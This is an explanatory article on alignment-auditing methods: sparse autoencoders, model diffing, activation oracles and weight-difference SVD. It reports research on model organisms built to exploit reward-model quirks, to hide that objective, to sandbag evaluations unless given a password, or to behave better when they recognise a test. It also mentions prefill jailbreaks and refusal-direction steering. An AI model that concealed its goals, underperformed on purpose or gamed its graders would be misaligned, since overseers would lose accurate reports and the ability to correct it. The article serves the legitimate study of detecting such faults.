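# Alignment-auditing methods that content-policy red teaming never needed

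## What content-policy red teaming and alignment auditing each look for

In alignment auditing, auditors look for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours in an AI model, and for their causes. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Alignment auditing developed alongside the older practice of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. In content-policy red teaming, testers look for inputs that make a model produce output its developer forbids, such as insults, private data or help with a crime.

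Auditors have borrowed a good deal from red teamers, but they also use four families of methods that came from elsewhere. Some auditors use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break a model's internal state into labelled parts. Model diffing compares a model with an earlier version of itself to find what training changed. Auditors also use search and attribution to look for the training documents behind a behaviour. With steering and noise injection, they disturb the model's internal numbers and observe how its behaviour changes. Red teamers did without most of these methods for years because of what they count as a finding.

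### A search with a judge at the end

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, described red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. At the AI company Anthropic, they recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk an AI assistant into saying obnoxious or harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' judgement. They collected 38,961 attacks and used the workers' choices to train a second model to score replies for harm. They then used that model to make their chatbots safer.

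In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind automated the search in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They defined the task as finding inputs x for which a classifier r(x, y) classifies y, the reply of the target model (the model under test), as harmful. One language model writes test questions, the target answers them, and the classifier picks out the harmful replies, so the method doesn't need access to the target's internals. The classifier can be a trained network that recognises offensive text, or a few lines of code that check for a social security number.

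In their first run, the researchers put half a million generated questions to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The classifier marked the replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 percent, as offensive. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for drawing offensive replies, and the rate rose above 40 percent. By then 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it was so effective at drawing offensive replies.

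*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) compares the search for harmful outputs to finding a needle in a haystack, but adds that real failures are often unforeseen, so the searcher has only a vague description of the needle and a haystack full of different ones. The paper proposes sampling the model's outputs, having people label them, training a classifier on the labels, and only then attacking the model. The resulting classifier is better suited to the model, but it still judges outputs. In every version, finding forbidden text is both the goal of the search and the proof that it succeeded, so a red team can count an offensive joke as a failure without knowing why the chatbot told it.

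### A fault that no filter flags

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) define alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. The behaviours they study include flattery, secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. A single flattering answer or argument against a regulation breaks no rule, but an unintended, persistent tendency towards either would worry a developer.

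Because nobody knows for certain what is hidden in an ordinary model, researchers practise on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known fault. They usually add the fault by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text. The best-known example concerns reward models. When developers train a chatbot, they often have a separate model, the reward model, score its answers, and they adjust the chatbot towards whatever scores well. The reward model can have quirks, and a chatbot that learns to exploit them will score well without serving its users.

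Anthropic built a model with this fault for an exercise in which human teams tried to find it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it in three stages from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, and published the new model with its training data.

They began by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents claiming that reward models have 52 preferences, all of them invented. One is that reward models score a recipe higher if it contains chocolate, even where chocolate is out of place. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists others: reward models supposedly prefer the atomic number in brackets after a chemical element, the population after the name of a country, and at least one decimal place on any number.

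The second stage trained the model to act on the preferences it knew about. The researchers sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts, counted how many of the relevant preferences each answer catered to, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. They then used direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, to push the model towards the high-scoring answers and away from the low-scoring ones. The finished model also catered to five preferences that the researchers had left out of this stage, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

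In the last stage, the researchers trained the target model to conceal its objective, using conversations that Anthropic's model Claude generated to draw out a confession and training the target to prefer replies that gave nothing away. In one exercise, the target had to complete a sentence about the root cause of the chocolate in its recipes. Its completion mentioned reward models penalizing any discussion of flaws in training before this stage, but patterns in what pleases users afterwards. Automated questioning had readily drawn out the objective earlier, but now almost never did, even when the questioner knew the preferences in advance.

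If a user asks this model for a vegetable stew and it adds a square of dark chocolate, no content filter will flag the recipe, and some cooks would approve. The fault lies in the model's reason for adding the chocolate. Another model might give the same recipe because its training data held many Mexican sauces. A judge of the form r(x, y) would have to return the same verdict on both, since the question and the answer are identical. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), makes the general point that two models can match in all their inputs and outputs and still compute those outputs in very different ways.

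Questioning the model can still reveal the fault. Someone who collected a few hundred recipes would notice the chocolate, and someone who read widely enough might notice the decimals too. But a list of oddities does not show whether they have one cause or fifty, which a developer needs to know to fix the model. A developer who trained the chocolate away would still have a model that caters to imagined scorers, and the five preferences held out of the second stage show that such a model can produce behaviour it was never trained on.

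### What an auditor has to be given

To look for the causes of a model's behavior, an auditor needs more access than a chat window provides. A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. When the model processes a text, it uses the weights to compute further numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The last step gives a logit, or raw score, to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

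A black-box method uses only what goes into the model and what comes out. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes even unusual requests in this category, such as having the model continue a half-written message from the user. A white-box method reads or changes the weights or activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) took both terms from security and software testing, along with grey-box access, which gives a partial view, for example of the probabilities behind each token. The paper also introduced the term outside-the-box access for information about how the developer made the model, including its training data. An auditor can have any of these kinds of access without the others. For example, an auditor with the full weights can learn little from them about which documents the model was trained on.

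The four families differ a good deal in what they ask of a developer.

| Family | Weights or activations | Earlier version of the model | Training data | Permission to alter the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Activations | No | Not required | No |
| Model diffing | For most methods; some need only logits | Yes | No | Not as a rule |
| Search and attribution over training data | Not for search; usually for attribution | No | Yes | No |
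| Steering and noise injection | Activations for steering, weights for noise | No | No | Yes |

Model diffing fits least well into the division between black-box and white-box methods. Kocher and colleagues' method compares the logits of a fine-tuned model with those of the model it came from, using ordinary web text and no activations. An outsider could run it without seeing any weights if the developer returned full logits for both versions, though access to the older version would then be the harder to get.

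Most outside evaluators get much less access. Current third-party evaluations typically have black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that time is also short. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Access can stay limited even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and that they could not query the main model involved.

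Goyal, Cen and Ho also measured how an auditor's access to a model affects its results. They trained small networks as auditors and gave them increasing access to the target, starting with its answers alone, then adding its logits and then its hidden layers, from the one nearest the output inward. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output made the crucial difference in telling lies from honest replies in four large language models, and deeper access added little. Extra queries and a larger auditing network mattered more than access when estimating how unequally a simple classifier treats two groups. However, the lie detectors learned from labelled lies, and an auditor who does not yet know what the fault is has no equivalent labels.

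### Where the methods came from

All four families of methods have origins outside red teaming. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding, which represents a signal as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary; they cite a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field. Influence functions, a standard tool for attributing behaviour to training data, estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were altered or removed. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) credits them to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics. Model diffing and steering grew out of interpretability research.

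Some people who tested content safeguards also looked inside the model. A gradient measures how much each small change to an input would raise or lower a chosen score, and computing one requires the weights. Perez and colleagues cite work from 2019 that used gradients to search for inputs that made models fail, but they set the approach aside because it tends to produce nonsense strings that no user would type. The gradient in such an attack only guides the search. The tester still runs the resulting input and judges the output, and the finding would stand if someone had found the same input by luck. An auditor who reads a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, treats the internal reading itself as evidence.

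Steering is harder to classify, because researchers applied it to content safeguards early. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Arditi and others averaged a model's activations on requests it refused, subtracted the average on requests it answered, and obtained a direction tied to refusal. Pushing activations along that direction, or away from it, strongly changed how often the model refused. The work investigated the cause of a content-policy behaviour, and anyone who wanted to defeat the policy could use it, but it came from people studying how models work.

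Prefilling, by contrast, passed from red teaming to auditing. A tester writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) cites earlier work that used the technique for jailbreaking, or getting past a model's safeguards, and later work that used it to recover partial hints about hidden objectives. User persona sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, came out of auditing but relies on a similar weakness, since a model that has learned to withhold information when it answers as the assistant may reveal it in another role. Both are black-box methods, and both are part of the baseline questioning that auditors compare with the four families.

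Red teaming and alignment auditing are hardest to tell apart when they involve training data. Perez and colleagues found that a joke about dyslexic people, one of their chatbot's offensive replies, appeared 546 times in the training corpus, and they suggested removing such text before training future versions. They also found 1,709 replies that contained 13 consecutive words from the corpus. These red teamers were using training data to explain where outputs came from three years before Anthropic's exercise.

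The red teamers' word search worked because the output was a copy of its source. The chocolate in the stew comes from documents about how reward models score recipes, and those documents need not share a single sentence with the recipe. Filtering the corpus for harmful text would not have helped either, because such documents don't violate a content policy. These methods do have a precursor in red teaming, since red teamers sometimes asked about causes. But they usually did so after the classifier had found a failure, and a word search was often enough to explain it.

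## Sparse autoencoders: reading features in models with a known fault

If a model adds chocolate to a stew to please an imagined scorer, its activations may contain some trace of the scorer. But activations are hard to read. Each layer of Llama 3.3 70B, for example, represents every token as a list of 8,192 unlabeled numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites such a list as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and try to work out what each one stands for.

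Researchers had earlier tried reading a network's units, or neurons, one at a time, and found many that responded to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 8,192 dimensions has room for only 8,192 directions at right angles to each other. If a network uses more, some must overlap, and reading along one direction also picks up traces of its neighbours. The overlap does little damage as long as most features are inactive on any given text, and SAEs also rely on most features being inactive.

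### How an autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector h and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary: z = ReLU(Wh + b). W and b are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder holds one direction d for each feature and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths: ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … Barez and colleagues give the standard training loss, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

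loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features, and λ sets its weight.

For example, take an invented model whose activations have only two numbers, and a dictionary of three features. The recipe feature has the direction (1, 0), the grader feature (0.6, 0.8) and the French feature (0, 1). While the model writes a stew recipe, its activation is (2.2, 1.6). If the rows of W are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1, 1), and b is zero, the encoder computes 1, 2 and −0.6, and ReLU turns the −0.6 into 0. The decoder then returns 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which is exactly the original. The same activation could be split in other ways:

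| Features used | Strengths | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and grader | 1 and 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Recipe and French | 2.2 and 1.6 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Grader only | 2.6 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 0.90 |

The recipe and French features also reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is lower for recipe and grader. An auditor who saw that result would look for a connection between graders and stew.

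The penalty adds up strengths rather than counting active features because the count stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Researchers also fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, without using fewer features.

The penalty also makes strengths come out too low. In the example, strengths of about 0.97 and 1.97 give a loss of 0.297, slightly lower than the loss for the correct answer. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features, where k is commonly between 32 and 150.

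Real dictionaries are much larger. The AI company Goodfire trained an SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B on a large collection of chatbot conversations and published it. It has 65,536 features, eight for each number in the activation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5.5 percent of these features are dead, meaning they are almost never active.

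### Labels and what auditors do with them

Training produces directions and strengths, but it doesn't establish what the features mean. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and usually have a language model describe what those texts have in common. Because the label summarises the strongest examples, it may not fit the weaker ones. It also doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output.

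The dictionary can also mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words beginning with S that stays inactive on "short", because a separate feature for that word has absorbed part of the S feature's direction. A deception feature could miss a particular kind of lie in the same way, so an auditor can't treat its inactivity as evidence of honesty. The choice of features is also partly arbitrary. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, although common and clear ones are more stable.

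Even a good score for a set of labels is weak evidence. Shi and colleagues cite work in which researchers kept an SAE's directions close to their random starting values, and the SAE still scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several standard evaluations. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend testing what a feature does. Removing the feature should remove the labeled concept from the model's output, activating it alone should produce that concept, and neither change should affect other concepts much.

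An auditor investigating the chocolate model might begin with a few hundred recipe requests and a similar number of ordinary questions for comparison. They would run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer and pass them through the encoder. Nobody can study 65,536 features by hand, so the auditor would then rank them, perhaps by average strength, by how often they are among the ten strongest, or by how much stronger they are on recipes than on other questions.

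The auditor then reads the labels near the top, along with the texts behind them, and forms a hypothesis. If a grader feature ranks high on recipes, for example, the model might be adding chocolate because it expects a score. The auditor can test this by changing the prompt, perhaps to state that nobody will score the answer, and counting how often chocolate appears. The auditor can also steer the model by subtracting the feature's direction from its activations as it writes. If the chocolate stays, the auditor needs another hypothesis or a better feature.

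The choice of ranking matters a lot, because ranking by strength favours features that are active on almost everything. Some of the strongest features in the unmodified Llama 3.3 have labels such as "Grammatical connectors and list formatting".

### Ranking features by their effect on an answer

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI tried to rank features by how much each contributed to a particular answer. They start from a simple experiment, which is to replace the activation along one feature's direction with its average value over many prompts and see whether the model becomes less likely to give the answer. But this test needs a separate run of the model for each feature, and OpenAI's SAEs typically have about two million.

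They therefore estimated the result from the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss on the answer changes as the activation changes. (The loss here is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability.) With a for the activation, ā for its average and d for the feature's direction, the estimate at each token of the prompt is:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Suppose the activation along a feature's direction is 3, the average is 1, and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit of increase. The attribution is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. Setting the feature back to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4, making the answer about a third less likely. A feature scores high only if it favours the answer and is unusually active on the prompt. The gradient alone would also pick out features that could have caused the answer but were not active. The estimate is poor if the gradient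 changes a lot between the average and the actual value.

The researchers tested the method on a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had also begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. They computed the attribution for both answers, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over the pairs. Subtracting cancelled out whatever the prompt contributed equally to both answers.

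Many of the top 100 features were obviously connected with misbehaviour. The researchers compared each feature's direction with the directions the model uses for output words. The closest word was "outrage" for the top feature and "murdering" for the second, and "fraudulent", "hacker" and "satan" appeared in the top 14.

To check the ranking, the researchers steered with each feature, either suppressing it in the misaligned model or activating it in a separate, well-behaved model, and GPT-5 graded the new answers. Many features changed the rate of misalignment in the expected direction. They also ranked features by how much their activations differed between the two models, an approach from OpenAI's earlier work. Fewer of the top 100 features in that ranking changed the rate as expected, and the average effect was smaller.

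They repeated the experiment with a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, this time with 148 pairs. The same feature ranked first. Steering with it also had the strongest effect of any feature in both cases, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable endorsement by 40 percent.

The feature's label depended on how the researchers examined it. The words closest to its direction included "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". GPT-5 described it as long political argument and emotionally charged commentary, based on the texts that activated it most. Steering with the feature produced aggressive text, often with violent rhetoric. The researchers settled on the label "provocative". An auditor looking for the cause of bad health advice might have passed over the feature if they had only GPT-5's description, because it would have seemed to be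 about politics.

The increases in misalignment from steering don't prove that the features cause it, since a grader would probably mark incendiary text as misaligned wherever it came from. Misalignment also dropped when the researchers suppressed features in the misaligned model, which is better evidence. The method needs examples of the bad behaviour to start from, so it can help explain a known fault but won't find unnoticed ones.

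### Two models that hid their ability

Sandbagging, or performing below one's real ability on an evaluation, is harder to notice because a sandbagging model's answers can look like a weaker model's. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.3 70B for a blind exercise. Both underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, Cedar broadly and Oak selectively. Nobody used SAEs during the exercise. The researchers applied Goodfire's SAE to both models afterwards, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

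They first ran the models on 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and noted the ten strongest features for each instruction. The table shows how many instructions had each feature in their top ten. A dash means the feature was not among that model's ten most frequent.

| Feature label (shortened) | Unmodified Llama | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a programming error and its solution | – | 100 | 9 |
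| Careful language with hedging | – | 68 | 99 |
| Should reject the user's request | – | – | 60 |
| Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | – | 81 | 35 |
| Step-by-step mathematical and logical reasoning | 20 | – | – |

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the features for errors, hedging and refusal might have made an auditor suspicious, even without the original model for comparison. But the Alpaca instructions were the harmless comparison set, not the tests the models were trained to fail, so the features might be a side effect of fine-tuning. The Indonesian and Malay feature is another reason for caution. Either it was active for reasons its label does not capture, or fine-tuning changed the activations enough that labels made for the original model no longer fitted.

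The results on the evaluations were harder to interpret. The strongest feature in the unmodified Llama was labeled "The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request", although the model had not explicitly refused anything. This feature was not among its top 20 on the Alpaca instructions. An auditor who saw this contrast could easily have accused an honest model of sandbagging. The same feature ranked second in Oak, with less than half the total activation.

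The researchers also searched for features whose labels suggested sandbagging and found one for acknowledging that information might be incorrect. In Cedar, this feature was more active on evaluations than on ordinary instructions, particularly compared with the same model after it had received the password. It was not among the top features, so an auditor working down the ranking would not have reached it, and its activation strength was only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed. In Oak, the password did not significantly change the feature's activation.

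The researchers did not examine the honest models from the exercise, because each came from a different original model and would have needed a separate SAE. As a result, there is no estimate of the method's false-alarm rate. They also did not suppress any of the suspicious features to see whether the test scores rose. They say they are "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped the investigators.

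Cedar may also have been an unusually hard case. The researchers had trained it to imitate a weaker model's outputs, and they suggest that such training may teach a model to underperform by reflex, without clearly representing internally that it is doing so on purpose. In that case, there may have been no sandbagging feature for an SAE to find. They think a model with a fuller representation of its own sandbagging might be easier to catch, though they acknowledge that a real sandbagger might lack one.

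### Readers that answer in sentences

Some newer tools turn activations directly into sentences, so the auditor does not have to interpret a list of features. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play Taboo, in which it has to help the user guess a secret word, here "tree", without writing it. When the researchers questioned the oracle about the model's activations, its answers revealed both the aim of the game and the word.

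The standard recipe trains the oracle on conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification questions, and web text, where it predicts the words before or after a stretch of activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that even narrowly trained oracles could answer questions unlike those in their training, and that adding more kinds of training data improved them further.

But an oracle can get the right answer without revealing anything hidden. Activations contain much information about the text that produced them, so an oracle might reconstruct the text and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem, known as text inversion, as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Barez and colleagues cite a study showing that a system with no access to the target model's internals can solve standard tests of such tools.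 The Taboo example is more convincing because the secret word never appears in the model's messages, although a good player might guess it from the hints. *Building Better Activation Oracles* partly addresses these weaknesses by training the oracle on better conversations and giving it activations from several layers and positions at once.

Training an oracle also requires questions with known answers, which nobody has for a model's hidden goals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. Like an SAE, a natural-language autoencoder compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of the activation. Another, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation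 from the description alone. The verbalizer gets a larger reward when the reconstruction error is smaller.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. The researchers kept it readable by starting with copies of the target model, training them first on summaries written by Claude, and penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They measured success by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captured, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. To check whether the two models were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary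 meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. In one test, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then edited the descriptions to mention a penalty instead of a reward, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations at a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A change in a random direction had less effect. In a simpler test, a similar edit changed the rhyme in a couplet only about half the time.

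Natural-language autoencoders also produced descriptions with a substantial number of false statements about the text the model was processing, and further training did not reduce that number. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no such check for claims about what the model believed or intended, which matter most to auditors.

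Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. In one case, a code execution tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 ignored the result and gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with SAE-style features and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was active while the model was still processing the question.

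### Reading the neurons instead

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata challenged the main reason for training SAEs by arguing that most neurons are readable as they are. The essay's main estimates, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, come from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 percent of the resulting halves have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

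Cammarata thinks earlier researchers mistook unfamiliar concepts for random mixtures. People often cited a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars as evidence that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. Other neurons start with one meaning and branch out, such as one that first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". The older figures for how many neurons can be interpreted were certainly pessimistic. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500. Thezvi warns against comparing the 1.7 percent directly with the 90 percent for Qwen.

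Some of the reactions thezvi collected were enthusiastic. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the work might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Others doubt that the change is so large. IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and several of the examples still look mixed. "One main job" does leave room for interpretation, since a general enough description will fit almost any collection of texts. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

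If Cammarata is right, auditors could do some of their work without SAEs. Every model already has neurons, so Taylor and colleagues could have examined the honest models in their exercise without training an SAE for each. There would be no reconstruction error, and the units would not depend on the random starting point of a second network. The labels would still be hypotheses that an auditor would have to test by changing the model and watching what it does. Goodfire's SAE for Llama reads the running total that all the layers add to, which isn't made up of neurons, so the two approaches cover partly different parts of the model.

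A hidden goal could still be hard to find even if neurons were readable. Nanda worries that a harmless-looking neuron could be part of a harmful plan when active alongside others. Cammarata also expects deceptive behaviour to depend on many small parts, and thinks it may be easier to map the whole network first and then look for deception. Outside evaluators who get less than a week with a new model would probably need to get that map from the developer.

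## Model diffing: comparing a model with its earlier version

If a fault came from fine-tuning, it lies somewhere in what fine-tuning changed, which is usually a small part of the model, so an auditor may not need to map the whole network. Kocher and colleagues note that fine-tuning typically takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training, and they expect it mostly to shift the emphasis among things the model could already do. A feature for list formatting can top the ranking when an auditor reads one model alone, but with model diffing it should largely cancel out because the earlier version uses it too.

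Model diffing can also miss faults the model picked up in its original training, because both versions have them. The developer intended most of the changes made by fine-tuning, so the auditor still has to identify the suspicious ones.

### Comparing activations

The simplest approach is to run the same texts through both versions and read the activations with a single SAE. Anthropic describes using this approach in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), its safety report for that model. Researchers trained an SAE on a snapshot from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and checked that it also reconstructed the activations of other snapshots well. They then ranked its features by how much their average activation rose between an early snapshot and the finished model.

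On scenarios that tempt the model into blackmail, sabotage or other misconduct, several of the ten features that rose the most were about fakery. A feature for fake or suspicious content rose the most on two of the test sets. For one of those sets, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, before the model wrote anything, so the increase could not simply have come from the model remarking that the scenario looked like a test. The result matters for the rest of the system card because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use.

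The ranking was also noisy. On ordinary chat questions the changes were large, but the features mostly tracked the markers that separate speakers. None of the features that changed during training related to deception or secrecy, which Anthropic found mildly reassuring but far from conclusive.

An SAE trained on one version may have no entry for something that only the other version represents. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, give the standard form. Each model has its own encoder. The crosscoder averages the two sets of feature strengths, keeps only the strongest entries, z, and rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own decoder:

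x̂(base) = D(base) z

x̂(tuned) = D(tuned) z

Each feature therefore has one strength but two directions, one for each model. If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, the feature is no help in rebuilding the base model's activations, and its direction there ends up short. Researchers look for such features by comparing the two lengths:

R = ‖d(tuned)‖ / (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(tuned)‖)

R is 0.9 for a feature with lengths of 0.9 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, and 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally.

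Ordinary crosscoders cope badly with narrow fine-tuning. They can use only a limited number of features at once, and training fills those places with whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, which is usually something common that both models share. A false belief about cakes hardly affects the error on general text, so it rarely gets a place. Kassem and colleagues therefore reserved 80 percent of the dictionary for features that the models need not share, and added a term to the training loss:

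‖Δ − (D(tuned) − D(base)) z′‖²

Here Δ is the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation, and z′ contains only the reserved features. Shared features cannot lower this term, so the reserved ones have to account for the difference. The researchers also collected both models' answers to ordinary prompts and ran each answer through both models, because the effects of fine-tuning are stronger in what a model writes than in random web text.

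The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, steering with the three features that stood out most in each. In all ten, they found at least one feature whose effects and strongest examples matched the planted behaviour. The best earlier crosscoder produced such a feature for six. One organism had learned from synthetic documents that professional bakers recommend an oven at 450°F. The original model rejected this claim but endorsed it when the researchers pushed its activations along the feature they had found. Steering worked less well for an organism that had learned to express a love of cats, where the effects were weak and inconsistent unless the question was about favourite animals.

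A method built to find small differences might find them where there are none. To check this, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every reserved feature had an R between 0.492 and 0.506. The crosscoder's training mix included the organisms' own fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would not have, but leaving that data out made no qualitative difference.

The Activation Difference Lens compares two versions of a model without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random texts unrelated to the fine-tuning through both versions, subtracted the earlier version's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned version's, and averaged the differences across texts at each of the first five tokens. Averaging mostly removed the differences specific to individual texts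 and left what the fine-tuned model added to all of them.

They turned this average into words in two ways. They inserted it into a short prompt in place of one of the model's own activations and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also steered several models with it and asked them for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The cat-loving model, which had learned its preference from lists of numbers, offered a "cozy cat coffee". A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

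The researchers then gave these activation results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to identify the training objectives of 33 model organisms. Using at most five prompts to the models, the agent identified the broad objective for 91 percent of them. An agent that had no activation results but could use fifty prompts did so for 39 percent. The first agent also identified enough detail to earn one of the two highest grades for 30 percent of the organisms, compared with 1 percent for the second.

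### Comparing weights

An auditor who has both sets of weights can subtract them directly, which gives one difference matrix ΔW for each weight matrix in the model. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits such a matrix into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation points along one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, u, to the output. The singular value σ sets each piece's strength, and the pieces are ordered by it.

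*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* tests keeping only the first piece of each weight difference, the one with the largest singular value. The researchers used AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms that each have one hidden behaviour and further training not to confess it. The first piece often dominated. They measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, which is close to 1 when the first piece dominates. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1, for example, give 11/9, or about 1.2, while three equal values give 3. In the organism they plotted, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

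The researchers guessed that the strongest piece held the hidden behaviour and the weaker pieces held the training to conceal it, so adding only the strongest piece to the original model would produce the behaviour without the concealment. One model organism praises the work of Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. When asked to name a quirk it would rather not mention, the full version replied that it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated version said it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

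The researchers asked each truncated model 15 questions of this kind and had GPT-5 make ten guesses from the answers. At least one guess was right for 85 to 98 percent of the organisms that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, depending on the type of concealment training. For organisms that had learned from example conversations, the figure was 18 to 38 percent.

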